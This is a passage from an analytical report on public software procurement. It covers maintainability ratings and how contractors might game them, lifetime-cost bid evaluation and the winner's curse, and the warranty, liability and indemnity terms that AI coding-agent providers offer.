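The four scores average about −0.6, which is closest to −, or poor. Heitlager and colleagues use the same five grades as an example and get the same result. They don't think the overall score adds much, because the separate scores show where the problems come from. In this case the ministry should ask the contractor to break up the most complex units first.

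Suppose the tax rule is 25 lines long, so its forty copies account for 1,000 of the duplicated lines. If the contractor replaces them with a single copy, duplication falls to about 10.2 percent, but the duplication grade stays at −. The overall rating doesn't change either, although next year's tax change will take one edit instead of forty. If the rule were only five lines long, the model wouldn't count its copies as duplicates unless the lines around them matched too.

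A rating therefore describes the general condition of the code and can miss the problem that costs the buyer most. A ministry that knows it will change the tax rates every year should also require the contractor to store each rate in one place, which a programmer can check quickly.

### Stars, the benchmark and the certificate

SIG has revised the model many times but was still using it in 2024, according to Bruntink (2024), in *SIG Research Review*. SIG now rates a system from one to five stars by comparing it with others it has measured. *Standardized code quality benchmarking for improving software maintainability* (Baggen, Correia and colleagues, 2011) explains that SIG sets the limits for each rating so that 5 percent of systems get one star, 30 percent each get two, three and four, and 5 percent get five. The benchmark held about 200 systems in May 2010, and SIG's *Maintainability Model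 2024 update* reports more than 18,000 in the company's database.

SIG recalculates the limits at least once a year, and most have become stricter as the software in the benchmark has improved. In 2017 a program could earn four stars for complexity if no more than 24.3 percent of its lines were in units with a complexity above 5. In 2018 the limit was 21.1 percent (Wijnmaalen, Chen and colleagues, 2019, *The Relation between Software Maintainability and Issue Resolution Time*). A contractor responsible for a payroll program of 50,000 lines exactly at the old limit would have had to simplify 1,600 lines to keep its four stars, even if the program had not changed. A ten-year contract should therefore say whether "four stars" refers to the limits in the year of signing or those in the current year. Using the limits from the year of signing is fairer to a contractor working for a fixed price.

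TÜVIT, a German certification company, issues a maintainability certificate based on these ratings. According to Baggen and colleagues, a system needed at least three stars overall, at least two on each part of the rating, and a description of its main components. About 65 percent of the systems in the benchmark have three stars or more, so the certificate mainly excludes the worst third.

Few companies seem to have wanted a TÜVIT maintainability certificate. TÜV NORD's *List of maintainable IT products* shows nine certificates held by five organisations, and only one certificate runs past February 2026. The true number could be higher, because customers may keep their certificates off the list. One of the nine, which TÜVIT (2024) awarded to T-Systems for Mobilithek, uses criteria from another company, TIOBE. A contract that requires "a TÜVIT maintainability certificate" should therefore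 specify which criteria apply.

A bidder can't show a certificate for custom software, because the program doesn't exist yet, so the ministry would have to make the rating an acceptance criterion.

### Counting weaknesses instead

The 2021 standard ISO/IEC 5055 lists specific code weaknesses for tools to find and count. A contract could ban some of these weaknesses or limit their number relative to the code's size. Borg (2024) mentions both options in *Quality Requirements for Code* but finds the standard's guidance on them vague.

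In a contract, a count of weaknesses has some advantages over a star rating. It doesn't depend on how good other companies' software is, so the requirement stays the same from year to year. Each weakness is also on a particular line of code, so the ministry can point it out and the contractor can correct it like an ordinary fault. But a ministry that learns its payroll software has 300 weaknesses still has to find out whether that is a lot. The count also gives the same weight to a weakness in the tax calculation and one in a report that nobody will ever change.

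### How well ratings predict later trouble

The best-known test of SIG's ratings is by Bijlsma, Ferreira, Luijten and Visser (2012). They took versions of ten open-source programs from different dates and compared each version's rating with how long reported issues stayed open. The correlation between a better rating and faster resolution was 0.64 for defects and 0.53 for enhancements, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Baggen and colleagues cite an earlier thesis by Bijlsma in which issues were resolved three times as fast in four-star systems as in two-star systems.

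Wijnmaalen and colleagues repeated the comparison using SIG's 2018 model, 120 versions of the same ten programs, and the original figures on how fast issues were resolved.

| Correlation with faster resolution | 2010 model | 2018 model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating, defects | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Overall rating, enhancements | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Changeability or modifiability, defects | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Modularity, defects | Not measured | −0.30 |

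Squaring a correlation shows roughly how much of the variation in speed the rating accounts for. For defects, that share falls from about 41 percent to 11 percent. Wijnmaalen and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the new modularity score, since defects took longer to correct in programs that scored better on it. A buyer that wants easy changes might do better to require a minimum score for modifiability than a minimum overall rating.

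Even the older result is weaker than it looks. Five of the ten programs supplied 102 of the 120 versions, and successive versions of a program resemble each other, so the sample holds much less information than 120 separate programs would. The time an issue stays open also differs from the time spent working on it. In an open-source project, a fault may wait a hundred days because no volunteer finds it interesting, then take an hour to correct. Resolving issues three times as fast therefore doesn't mean resolving them at a third of the cost.

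Tornhill and Borg (2022) come closer to measuring cost in *Code Red*. They studied 30,737 files from 39 companies' private codebases, scored with the commercial tool CodeScene. Files with low scores had 15 times as many defects as those with high scores, and resolving an issue in them took 124 percent more development time on average. At that rate, the buyer in the shortcuts example, who spends an extra 40,000 a year on changes, would have spent about 32,000 a year on changes to sound code.

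But the comparison has the same problem as comparing fixed-price with hourly projects. A file that calculates overtime for shift workers is probably more complicated than one that prints an address, so it may get a worse score and have more faults however well somebody wrote it. Tidying up the code might then save much less than you would expect from the 124 percent figure. Borg himself says the research needs causal analysis.

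Sjøberg and colleagues' maintenance experiment with six developers found a much weaker effect. They examined 12 "code smells", signs of bad design such as a unit that does too many jobs. After adjusting for each file's size and number of changes, they found that none of the 12 was linked to significantly more work. The sample was small, but the researchers measured the time spent on each file directly.

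These results are compatible if size matters most, since SIG's model includes both the volume of code and the length of units. Borg, Breid and colleagues (2025) also note in *QUPER-MAn* that counting lines often works surprisingly well. So there is fair evidence that badly rated code tends to cause more trouble, but little evidence of how much a buyer would save by insisting on one more star. All these studies examined code written by people, so the results may not apply to AI-written code.

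### Putting a score in the contract

Baggen and colleagues suggested in 2011 that development contracts could require a certifiable rating. Their example of a public buyer, however, involved a system already in use. The justice ministry of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia used a program called BASIS-Web to run its prisons, including to calculate how long each prisoner must stay. SIG and TÜVIT rated it somewhat below comparable systems and below what the ministry and its contractor had expected. The ministry learned where to spend money on improvements, but the rating came too late to affect acceptance.

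American federal agencies often attach a quality assurance surveillance plan to a contract. The plan sets out what the agency will inspect and what standard the work must meet. 18F, a US government technology team that was closed in March 2025, published a sample plan for custom software. It required tests that run at least 90 percent of the code, no errors from an automatic style checker and documentation of the main functions. An agency can still use such terms without 18F, but someone who can read code must inspect the deliveries.

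Borg wants public buyers to set maintainability requirements before choosing a supplier, keep measuring the code after launch and treat failure to meet them as a breach of contract. His example is a hypothetical purchase by the Swedish Forestry Agency, which expects to add major features to a planning tool for ten years. The proposal is sensible, but he cites no real contract in which it has worked. He also says that how best to use maintainability measures in requirements is an open question.

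Few companies seem to set such requirements even for themselves. Borg and colleagues received 29 survey responses and interviewed five practitioners in depth. Nobody described a way of setting numerical targets, apart from automatic checks that stop programmers from making the code worse. Written requirements usually referred to vague coding conventions. One respondent called maintainability "just something developers are somehow supposed to make happen". The researchers first invited CodeScene's customers, who pay for help with maintainability, so companies in general may do even less.

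As a remedy, they propose that a company plot its current score beside the scores of the best and worst tenth of its industry, then choose a target after estimating the cost of reaching it. They tried an early version with three practitioners but have not yet tested whether it leads to better code. The sample screen in SIG's 2024 update shows the same idea, with a target of 4 stars for public-facing systems and 2 for those near the end of their life, where a buyer has little reason to pay for more.

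The accuracy of the rating determines how much money has to depend on it. Suppose the ministry permanently keeps part of the price if the payroll software gets a poor rating. In the shortcuts example, the contractor saves 60,000, so its expected loss from taking shortcuts must exceed 60,000.

| Chance that tangled code fails | Chance that sound code fails | Amount needed to deter shortcuts | Careful contractor's expected loss |
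|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | More than about 71,000 | About 3,500 |
| 70% | 10% | More than 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 30% | More than 300,000 | 90,000 |

The percentages are invented. In the last row, a careful contractor would have to add 90,000 to its price to cover the risk of an unfair result, more than the shortcuts save. A ministry could instead let the contractor improve the code and resubmit it, as it would after a failed acceptance test. This is less harsh on careful firms, but it also gives a careless firm time to work on the score rather than the code.

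### How contractors can game the score

In the worked example, the contractor could add tests that run nearly all of the code but never check the results. Raising the share of code run by tests from 65 to 96 percent would lift the payroll system's overall rating from poor to average. Heitlager and colleagues warned that developers who know test coverage is being measured may raise it without doing more real testing, but didn't say how often this happens. Such tests would also reach the 90 percent coverage in 18F's sample plan. The plan also called for the tests to be meaningful, which a person has to judge.

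SIG's later versions leave test coverage out of the maintainability rating, but a contractor could still game the rating in other ways. It could split a unit with a complexity of 60 into seven short units that run one after another, leaving the logic as hard to follow as before. It could also add 10,000 lines of simple code to the payroll program, which would reduce the very complex units from 6 percent of the program to 5 percent and raise the complexity grade from −− to −.

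The Software Improvement Group (SIG) makes its limits for four stars available to software producers, through guidance linked from its *Software analysis based on international standards*. Contractors can therefore aim precisely at the limits, but keeping them secret would be worse, because a contractor can't price a requirement it doesn't know. Heitlager and colleagues chose measures that programmers could influence by changing the code, because they had seen developers dismiss the Maintainability Index, which the developers felt they couldn't control.

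Using several measures makes some tricks harder, because padding increases the volume of code and splitting units can create more connections between them. For tests, Heitlager and colleagues count the statements that check a result. *Test Code Quality and Its Relation to Issue Handling Performance* describes a later model that rates tests for completeness, effectiveness and maintainability. A contractor could still work around these measures by writing checks that always pass, such as checking that 2 equals 2.

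Gaming the score also takes the contractor time, and honest improvement may be just as easy if programmers watch the score from the first week. They are much more likely to game it if they learn on the last day that the payroll system is half a star below the required rating. The ministry should therefore measure the code about once a month during development and have an outside programmer read the most complex units before the final payment.

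### Architecture and knowledge of the domain

Even an honestly obtained score covers only part of what makes changes expensive. Every unit of the payroll program could be short and simple even if the design assumes that each person has one job. Adding people who work in two departments would then mean changing most of the program. One of Simula's four systems had a structure far too elaborate for its purpose, and a program like that might still get quite a good rating because it is built from many small pieces.

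SIG tried to fill this gap with the two measures behind its modularity score. Both depend on someone deciding what a program's main components are, and there can be more than one reasonable way to divide a program. The negative correlation in Wijnmaalen and colleagues' study suggests that the measures didn't work well, at least for those ten programs.

Drawing on interviews, Borg and colleagues list large costs that stand in the way of improving code, some of which may not directly affect the score. They include changing the architecture, recovering lost knowledge of how a system works, and finding people who understand the field it serves. For the payroll, somebody has to know why night staff who joined before a certain year get a different allowance. If the contractor's only expert on pay rules leaves, the next change becomes more expensive, but the rating stays the same.

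According to Baggen and colleagues, SIG's consultants discuss with developers how they organised the code and ask managers about their plans for the system. These conversations should reveal problems that measurements miss, but they rely on expert judgement, which is harder to write into a contract than a number. A buyer could use the rating to reject very poor code, then have an outside programmer make a timed change to check whether the documentation explains the code that passes.

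### When the seller of the measure does the measuring

SIG designed the model, keeps the benchmark, sells advice and software based on the ratings, and runs a laboratory that awards them. TÜVIT (2024) licensed that laboratory under criteria that TÜVIT and SIG jointly own. The only other laboratory on TÜV NORD's *List of Recognized Evaluation Bodies* is TIOBE's, with an expiry date of January 2025. Much of the research also comes from people with an interest in the result. Two of the four researchers behind the 2019 replication, including Bijlsma, worked for SIG, and Borg works for CodeScene.

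SIG has some safeguards. Its laboratory follows an international standard for testing laboratories, and one person carries out each evaluation while another checks it. A tool does the measuring, so an evaluator can't easily favour a client once the files are chosen. SIG employees also co-authored a study in which the correlation with defect resolution fell by half.

Evaluators can still disagree about which files to measure. Programmers often include code written by others, which an evaluator should leave out, and the score can depend on which code the evaluator puts in that category. When Wijnmaalen and colleagues remeasured one version of the program WebKit, they counted about 426,000 lines, compared with about 1.26 million in the original study, and couldn't explain the difference.

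The ministry should choose and pay the evaluator itself, because a contractor that paid could look for one who would leave out the contractor's worst files. The contract should also specify the model version and list which files count. An independent engineer could settle any dispute over the result, as in the telecoms contract.

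## Lifetime cost against lowest price in choosing a supplier

The ministry has to choose a contractor before there is any code to rate, so it has only each bidder's proposal and price to go on. Choosing the lowest price is simple, but it ignores later costs. Total cost of ownership includes them. It is the purchase price plus everything the buyer later pays to run, change and leave the system over a stated period.

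### Comparing two bids

A payment due later counts for less than one due today, because the buyer could invest the money in the meantime. At a discount rate of 5 percent, 105 due in a year counts as 100 now. Total cost of ownership is then:

TCO = P + Σ (Oₜ + Fₜ + Mₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ + X / (1 + r)ᴺ

P is the price, r is the discount rate and N is the number of years. For each year t from 1 to N, the buyer adds the costs of operating the system (O), repairing faults (F) and making changes (M). X is the cost of leaving the system at the end.

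Suppose the contractor that takes shortcuts bids 500,000 for the payroll and a careful firm bids 560,000. The table leaves out costs that are the same for both and assumes the ministry pays at the end of each year.

| | Bid with shortcuts | Careful bid |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 500,000 | 560,000 |
| Extra cost in year 1, discounted | 19,000 | 0 |
| Year 2 | 41,000 | 0 |
| Year 3 | 39,000 | 0 |
| Year 4 | 37,000 | 0 |
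| Year 5 | 35,000 | 0 |
| Total | 671,000 | 560,000 |

On price alone the ministry picks the wrong bid. On lifetime cost it picks the careful one, which is 111,000 cheaper.

Which bid costs less depends on how many years the ministry counts. After two years the shortcuts have cost slightly less than 60,000, so the cheap bid still costs about 140 less overall. Over three years, the careful bid costs about 39,000 less.

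### Who supplies the figure for later costs

The ministry can make this comparison only if it can foresee the 171,000. The cheap bidder won't mention it, and may not know about it either.

Using a rule of thumb for maintenance would make the comparison worse. If the ministry assumed that maintenance costs 15 percent of the purchase price each year, it would add 75,000 a year to the cheap bid and 84,000 to the careful one. Over five years, the careful firm's disadvantage would grow from 60,000 to about 99,000.

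The ministry could ask each bidder to estimate its own maintenance costs. But if bidders face no consequences for wrong estimates, this favors the most optimistic or least honest firm.

The ministry could also judge how likely each firm is to take shortcuts. In the example, the careful bid is worth the extra 60,000 if the cheaper firm is at least 35 percentage points more likely to take shortcuts. The ministry might detect a difference that large from trial work or ratings of each firm's earlier code, but probably not from a list of past clients.

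The remaining option is to make bidders quote a binding price for maintenance. The bidder then has to forecast the cost, and pays the difference if the forecast is too low.

### The World Bank's rule for recurrent costs

The World Bank lends to governments for development projects and sets rules for what they buy with the money. Under its *Procurement Regulations for IPF Borrowers* (2025), a government should ask for bids when it can specify its requirements in detail. When suppliers may offer different solutions, it should ask for proposals, which it scores on quality as well as price. In late 2026 the Bank's *Procurement Framework* page offered only proposal forms for information systems and listed the bid form among previous versions.

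A tender issued in April 2026 shows how a borrower counts later costs. The *Request for Proposals* (2026) from Sri Lanka's Ministry of Finance is for a system on which the government will run its own purchasing. The contractor must deliver the main features within 52 weeks and then maintain the system for three years. To compare prices, the ministry adds the present value of the maintenance, R:

R = Σ Rₓ / (1 + I)ˣ

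Rₓ is the maintenance price in year x, I is a discount rate of 9 percent, and the sum covers the three years. The yearly figures come from the bidder's price schedule, and the contractor can't adjust its prices later.

This puts a price on only the part of the deferred cost that the maintenance fee covers. In Sri Lanka the contractor must provide resources for quarterly releases that correct faults and meet new requirements. If that means a fixed number of programmers rather than finished changes, the buyer still pays for tangled code. The calculation also covers only three years and leaves out the cost of exit, although bidders must describe their exit arrangements in their project plans.

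The maintenance price must be at least 45 percent of the price for development and implementation. This presumably stops bidders from collecting nearly all their money at the start and then neglecting the system, but it can have an odd effect on a careful firm. Suppose maintaining sound payroll code costs 60,000 a year, shortcuts add the usual extra costs, and both firms quote exactly what they expect to spend.

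| Evaluated price over three years, at 9 percent | Bid with shortcuts | Careful bid |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum maintenance price | 743,000 | 712,000 |
| Maintenance at least 45 percent of development | 743,000 | 773,000 |
| Same minimum, but the careful firm moves about 50,000 from development to maintenance | 743,000 | 704,000 |

The minimum forces the careful firm to charge for more maintenance than its code needs, so it loses the contract. It can win again by charging less for development and more for maintenance. The minimum then works much like a retention, because the firm earns part of its pay for building the system only while maintaining it.

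Sri Lanka combines cost and quality in a single score:

Score = X · (lowest cost / bidder's cost) + (1 − X) · (bidder's technical score / best technical score)

Sri Lanka sets X, the weight on cost, at 70 percent. The *Request for Proposals* from Pakistan's Ministry of Information Technology and Telecommunication, for a national open-data system also financed by the World Bank, sets it at 40 percent. The difference matters if the maintenance price doesn't reflect the shortcuts and the payroll bids stay at 500,000 and 560,000. With Sri Lanka's weight, the careful firm wins only if the other firm's technical score is at least 25 percent below its own. With Pakistan's, a gap of just over 7 percent is enough.

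Giving quality more weight helps only if the technical score measures the right things. Sri Lanka's evaluators give marks for how configurable the design is and for features that affect lifetime cost, such as ease of expansion. But they mostly judge a written proposal, and a firm can describe a clear structure without building it.

### European and American rules

Directive 2014/24, the European Union's main law on public purchasing, lets authorities compare tenders by lifetime cost instead of price. They may count what they or other users will pay to buy, use, maintain and dispose of the product, along with environmental costs they can value in money. EU countries may forbid their authorities to award contracts on price alone.

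An authority that uses lifetime cost must say in the tender documents which data bidders have to supply and how it will calculate the cost from them. The ministry therefore can't add 171,000 to a bid after it arrives because it distrusts the firm. It would need a method that treats every bidder alike, and the directive doesn't prescribe one for software. If a price looks abnormally low, the authority must ask the bidder to explain it, and may reject the tender if the explanation isn't good enough.

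American agencies have often used a method called "lowest price technically acceptable", in which they buy the cheapest proposal that meets their minimum standard. Congress restricted this method for the Defense Department in 2016 and for civilian agencies in 2018. Under the 2018 law, civilian agencies had to avoid it for information technology services where practicable. To use it, an agency had to be able to describe its minimum requirements clearly and expect little or no benefit from anything better. It also had to determine that the lowest price reflected full life-cycle costs, including operation and support.

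An official could honestly make that last determination for the payroll unless they knew about the 171,000, so the rule protects the buyer only if somebody looks into later costs first.

### The winner's curse

Even if no bidder plans to take shortcuts, a buyer who chooses the lowest price tends to get a firm that has underestimated the work. Economists call this the winner's curse. Every bidder's estimate is somewhat wrong, and the lowest bid is more likely than the others to come from a firm that misunderstood the specification or overlooked something difficult.

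Jørgensen (2013), in *A Strong Focus on Low Price When Selecting Software Providers*, gives a formula for the size of the effect. It assumes that the bidders are right on average and that estimates and actual hours follow a normal distribution:

Expected overrun = (1 − ρ · sₐ / sₑ) · (1 − w)

Here ρ is the correlation between estimated and actual hours, and sₐ and sₑ are the standard deviations of the actual and estimated hours. The last term, w, is the chosen firm's estimate divided by the average estimate.

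In Jørgensen's example, ρ is 0.6, the estimates vary twice as much as the actual hours, and the client picks a bid at half the average. Under the formula's assumptions, the expected overrun is (1 − 0.3) × 0.5, or 35 percent of the average estimate. If the bidders estimated 1,000 hours on average, the winner planned for 500 and should expect to need 850, which is 70 percent more than it planned.

Inviting more bidders makes the problem worse. Suppose estimates have a standard deviation of 20 percent of their average. The lowest of three is typically about 17 percent below the average, and the lowest of ten about 31 percent. With Jørgensen's other figures, the expected overrun rises from 12 percent of the average estimate with three bidders to 22 percent with ten.

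Jørgensen's slides, *How to avoid disappointments in software projects (and life)*, describe a test in which 20 developers estimated and then completed the same five tasks. Lower estimates carried a higher risk of overrun. He argues that clients cause much of the overrun in software projects by the way they choose suppliers, and cites research that found in-house projects, where clients don't choose a supplier, had no overrun on average. This comparison is weaker evidence than the test because in-house projects also differ from outsourced ones in other ways.

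Under a fixed price, the contractor is supposed to bear any overrun, but the buyer can suffer too, because a contractor that is losing money will look for savings where the specification is vague. In a companion paper, *Failure Factors of Software Projects at a Global Outsourcing Marketplace*, Jørgensen gives maintainability and ease of use as examples. So the firm that bid 500,000 may have intended to write sound code and found halfway through that it couldn't afford to.

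### What happened in small projects

Jørgensen used records from vWorker, the website he also used to study trial work, to test the effect of low prices. The full dataset has 4,791,067 bids for 785,326 projects between 2001 and 2012. Most jobs were small, with a median price of $50. For the price analysis he dropped projects that had only one bidder or cost less than $100, which left 111,487 projects.

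Jørgensen counted a project as a failure if the client rated the work 3 or less out of 10, or if the project was cancelled after arbitration between client and contractor. By that definition, 28 percent of projects failed. When clients chose a bid 25 percent below the average, the likelihood of failure was 9 percent higher than with an average bid from a contractor with a similar record.

That 9 percent is an increase in the odds of failure, which are the number of failures for each success. If 28 percent of projects fail at the average price, about 30 percent fail at the lower price. About a third of clients chose a bid at least that far below the average.

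The contractor's record mattered more. Choosing a contractor that had failed in 15 percent of its earlier projects, rather than 5 percent, raised the odds of failure by a third. Clients who focused on price tended to choose contractors with weaker records. Jørgensen found that 22 percent of projects failed when the contractor's record was typical of those chosen by the least price-conscious clients, and 30 percent failed when it was typical of those chosen by the most price-conscious.

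A bid's size had zero correlation with the contractor's past ratings, so low bidders were generally no less skilled than high bidders. The price-conscious clients passed over better contractors who had bid for the same job.

Inexperienced clients might both choose cheap bids and manage projects badly. To check whether this explained the effect of price, Jørgensen added each client's past failure rate to the analysis, and the effect barely changed. He couldn't rule out every such explanation, because clients chose their contractors for reasons the data don't record.

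In the companion paper, Jørgensen examined how well a client could predict failure before work starts. He built a statistical model on projects from 2001 to 2008 and tested it on about 348,000 later ones. Here he counted every cancelled project as a failure, whether or not it went to arbitration. The model correctly classified 75 percent of the failures and 67 percent of the projects that didn't fail.

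Most of the warnings were false alarms because few projects failed. About 26 percent of the flagged projects failed, compared with 5.5 percent of the rest. A client could sensibly use such a warning as a reason to check a bidder more carefully, but not as a reason to reject the bidder.

In this model, clients who had worked with the contractor before had 83 percent lower odds of failure. A client's good record lowered the odds about as much as a contractor's. The effect of price grew with the size of the project.

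| Project price | Odds of failure with a bid at or above the average, compared with one at least 20 percent below it |
|---|---|
| Up to $100 | 5 percent lower |
| $100 to $1,000 | 27 percent lower |
| Over $1,000 | 35 percent lower |

If the pattern holds, low bids could be even riskier in a 500,000 project, but the largest job in the data cost $30,000. The model also treats a project with a single bidder as average-priced, which could exaggerate the benefit of avoiding cheap bids.

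Neither paper measures deferred cost. Clients rated the work soon after delivery, and Jørgensen doubts that they could properly judge several aspects of its quality by then.

### Whether lifetime estimates come true

A buyer that relies on lifetime cost also needs to know how accurate such estimates are. Jørgensen reports that his formula predicted overruns quite accurately on a set of real projects, but those were overruns in building the software, not in maintaining it. Nobody tested the extension estimates from his six contractors. Very few studies seem to compare the lifetime cost estimated when a buyer chose a supplier with what the buyer eventually paid.

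In Queensland, Chesterman estimated that the health payroll alone would cost about twelve times IBM's original price for many departments' systems, so any method that started from IBM's price would have missed most of the cost. But this was an exceptional failure, and estimates for ordinary projects may be much closer to the actual cost.

Sri Lanka's tender could provide a useful test, but is unlikely to before the end of 2030, when three years of maintenance might be over. Bidders fix their maintenance prices in advance, so besides checking whether the ministry paid the quoted fee, the test should include how much it paid for changes outside the fee and what the next contractor charges to take over.

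Keeping such records would take little work. The payroll ministry could save the table it used to compare bids and enter the actual costs beside the estimates each year. After a few purchases it would know whether its estimates were good enough to justify paying 60,000 more for a careful firm.

### The case for price

Choosing by price has advantages, because anyone can check which of two bids is lower and a losing bidder can see why it lost. A technical score, however, depends on judgement. In Sri Lanka, a bid earns another quarter of a criterion's marks if evaluators rate it as "marginally exceeding" the requirements instead of "meeting the requirements", and two honest evaluators could easily disagree about which rating applies.

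A dishonest evaluator could use the same freedom to help a friend. Calculating lifetime cost gives officials further choices, such as the discount rate and the number of years to count. In the payroll example, an official who wanted the cheap firm to win could count only the first two years of costs. Publishing the method before the bids arrive makes this harder. Sri Lanka's Ministry of Finance also keeps the price envelopes sealed until it has finished the technical scoring, then opens them in public.

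Comparing prices is also quick. Estimating lifetime cost requires people who understand maintenance, and for a small program their time could cost more than a better choice would save. There isn't much point in the estimate if the buyer will replace the system within a year.

Jørgensen's figures make a weaker case against low bids than his conclusion suggests. If the average bid is $1,000, a bid 25 percent lower saves $250 and raises the chance of failure by just under two percentage points. If the contractors have equally good records, the lower bid is the better choice unless a failure would cost the client about $14,000 or more. A failed payroll system could easily cost many times its price, but a failed website for a small shop probably wouldn't. The calculation leaves out any deferred costs that the client hadn't noticed when rating the work.

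The ministry can keep most of the advantages of choosing on price by asking for one fixed price that covers building the software, five years of fault repairs and a defined set of changes, and then choosing the lowest bid. The cheap firm would have to include the later costs of its shortcuts in its bid or pay for them itself. The ministry would still need to question a bid far below the rest, because a firm that has underestimated five years of work may ask for more money partway through, as ICL did with Libra.

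## The terms on which AI-delivered work is sold, 2023 to 2026

A fixed price for building, repairing and changing the payroll protects the ministry only if a supplier takes responsibility for the finished program. Who is responsible is less clear when an AI system writes the code. Several companies now sell coding agents, which are AI systems that can read a program, edit it and run its tests with little supervision.

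If the ministry's own staff run a coding agent, the provider sells access to the agent and nobody promises the ministry a working payroll. If the ministry hires a contractor whose programmers use an agent, the contractor promises a working payroll, and the provider makes its promises to the contractor. If the ministry pays an AI vendor for each completed task, the vendor promises not to charge for tasks that don't meet its own definition of "completed".

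### Running the agent yourself

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers get the output of its Claude models "as is", with no promise that it is accurate, complete or free of errors. Customers must judge whether the output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it before they use it.

OpenAI offers a little more. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, it promises that its services will broadly conform to their documentation. That promise covers the service, not the code it produces, and OpenAI does not guarantee that the service will meet the customer's requirements or that defects will be corrected. Its earlier *Business Terms*, which appear to date from 2023, had much the same promise, disclaimer and duty to check the output. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) now cover agents too. The customer is responsible for what its agents do, and must set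 limits for them and review their actions.

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, promises the least. Its *Master Services Agreement* (2026) warrants only that the company legally exists and has the authority to sign. The agreement disclaims all liability for the consequences if a customer accepts Devin's output or fails to review it.

| Provider | Promise about the service's quality | Someone claims the code infringes their rights | General cap on liability |
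|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | Anthropic defends the customer, with exceptions | Fees for the previous 12 months |
| OpenAI | Conforms to its documentation | OpenAI defends API and enterprise customers, with exceptions | Payments in the previous 12 months |
| Cognition | None | The customer defends Cognition | Payments in the previous 12 months |

The caps are low compared with the deferred cost. Suppose the ministry pays 24,000 a year for an agent, and its programmers accept code with the same shortcuts as in the earlier example. Changes then cost an extra 40,000 a year, or 200,000 over five years. Even if the ministry proved that the provider had broken a promise, it would normally recover at most 24,000. Cognition also excludes "increased costs" from what a customer can claim, and that term fairly describes the extra 40,000 a year.

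The duty to review can also be expensive. In an invented example, a careful programmer who reads 200 lines an hour needs 250 hours to read a payroll program of 50,000 lines. At 80 an hour, that costs 20,000, nearly as much as a year's use of the agent. A ministry that compares the agent's price with a contractor's should include the cost of checking the code.

Like Cunningham's firm, a ministry that runs its own agent has to fix any technical debt itself, so no contractor profits at its expense. All three providers also let the customer own the output, as far as the law allows, so the ministry doesn't need escrow to get the source code.

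Cognition's terms also forbid customers to give Devin birth dates or bank account numbers without a separate written agreement, so the ministry would have to test its payroll project with invented staff records. They forbid using the service for activities in which a failure could injure someone, which probably rules out the drug pumps. Customers are also forbidden to publish benchmarks or other information about the service's performance, which makes it harder for buyers to learn from each other's experience.

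Buyers may be able to negotiate better terms than those in the published agreements. At Cognition, for example, a signed order form takes precedence over the standard terms.

### Claims about copied code

The providers have been more willing to protect customers against claims by third parties, such as the owner of code that an AI model might reproduce without permission. By the end of 2023, Anthropic had joined Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others in offering business customers some protection against intellectual property claims over output, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Anthropic's liability cap doesn't apply to these claims.

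The exceptions matter a lot for software because programmers routinely edit generated code and connect it to other programs. OpenAI's protection doesn't apply where the customer has modified the output or combined it with products from elsewhere. Read literally, that exception could cover most real systems. Anthropic's exception is narrower, because it applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the modification or combination. If Claude copied someone's sorting routine and the ministry merely connected it to a staff database, the ministry would have a good argument that the exception didn't apply.

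GitHub says its protection for customers of Copilot, its coding assistant, applies only if they have switched on a filter that detects duplicated code. *Customer Responsibility for All Code* (2026), a record from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes Copilot terms that leave users with "all responsibility" for their code, including any suggestions they use. GitHub's general terms also have a section on AI features, so a customer should check which document governs its account.

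Cognition puts this risk on the customer. It defines customer data to include Devin's output, and excludes customer data from its protection against infringement claims. Under another clause, the customer must protect Cognition if customer data infringes someone's rights. So if Devin copies someone else's code into the payroll system and the owner sues Cognition, the ministry may have to pay.

None of this protection helps with code that is merely hard to change, because nobody outside the ministry has a claim.

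### Why vendors avoid promises about output

Software vendors used to be fairly willing to promise that a product would work substantially as its documentation described. They increasingly exclude AI features from that promise, according to an article in the National Law Review. It is unclear how many AI contracts still include it. According to the website State of AI, TermScout and Stanford's CodeX found that 17 percent do. But the same page gives a liability cap for Anthropic that differs from the one in Anthropic's current terms, so the 17 percent figure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

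Vendors argue that an AI model can answer the same prompt differently each time and that even a good model is sometimes wrong. The output also depends on what the customer asked for. According to a guide for customers and suppliers on Mondaq, which republishes lawyers' articles, a supplier shouldn't be responsible for risks it can't see or control, and courts and insurers are unlikely to support unlimited liability for output. A provider that sells the same agent to a hobbyist and to a ministry that runs payroll can't easily set one price that covers the possible losses of both.

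This reasoning is stronger for a chatbot than for custom software. A chatbot produces new text for every customer, and nobody can check all of it in advance. But once an agent has written a payroll program, the program normally gives the same result for the same data, so the contractor can test it and have somebody read the code before offering a warranty. Uncertainty about what an agent will write is therefore a good reason for the agent's provider to refuse a warranty, but a poor reason for a contractor to refuse one on the finished program. The exception is a program that calls an AI model while it runs, for example to answer questions from staff.

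### What customers negotiate instead

British law doesn't fill the gap very well. It implies a promise that a supplier will use reasonable care and skill, according to another Mondaq article on AI agents that act for a business. A supplier can keep that promise by developing its agent carefully, even if the agent then makes a costly mistake. If the supplier was careless, the customer still has to prove that the carelessness caused the mistake, which is hard when the agent may not behave the same way twice.

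According to the article, the usual disclaimers will probably hold up reasonably well for agents that regularly hand work back to a person. They are less certain to hold up for agents that work without such checks, because English courts are reluctant to read a contract as reducing a supplier's main duty to a "mere declaration of intent". That reluctance might become an issue if a supplier advertises an agent as able to work alone and then relies on the customer's duty to review every action.

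Customers can ask for a trial against agreed criteria before they commit, and for a right to leave without giving a reason. They can also agree measures of the agent's behaviour and tie a warranty or part of the payment to them. The National Law Review article describes a similar compromise, with duties to test and monitor the system and separate liability caps for particular kinds of AI claim. These terms are more realistic than a promise that an agent will never be wrong. For a payroll system, the agreed measures should include how easily people can change the code.

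A customer that will use the agent for maintenance also needs to consider updates. According to Mondaq's guide for customers and suppliers, contracts that last tend to let the supplier change the model without asking, but require it to announce material changes and promise not to make the service materially worse. They also provide support for old versions for a limited time. If the ministry expects an agent to put in new tax rates every year, it should test each new version on the same sample changes before relying on that version.

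### When a contractor uses the agent

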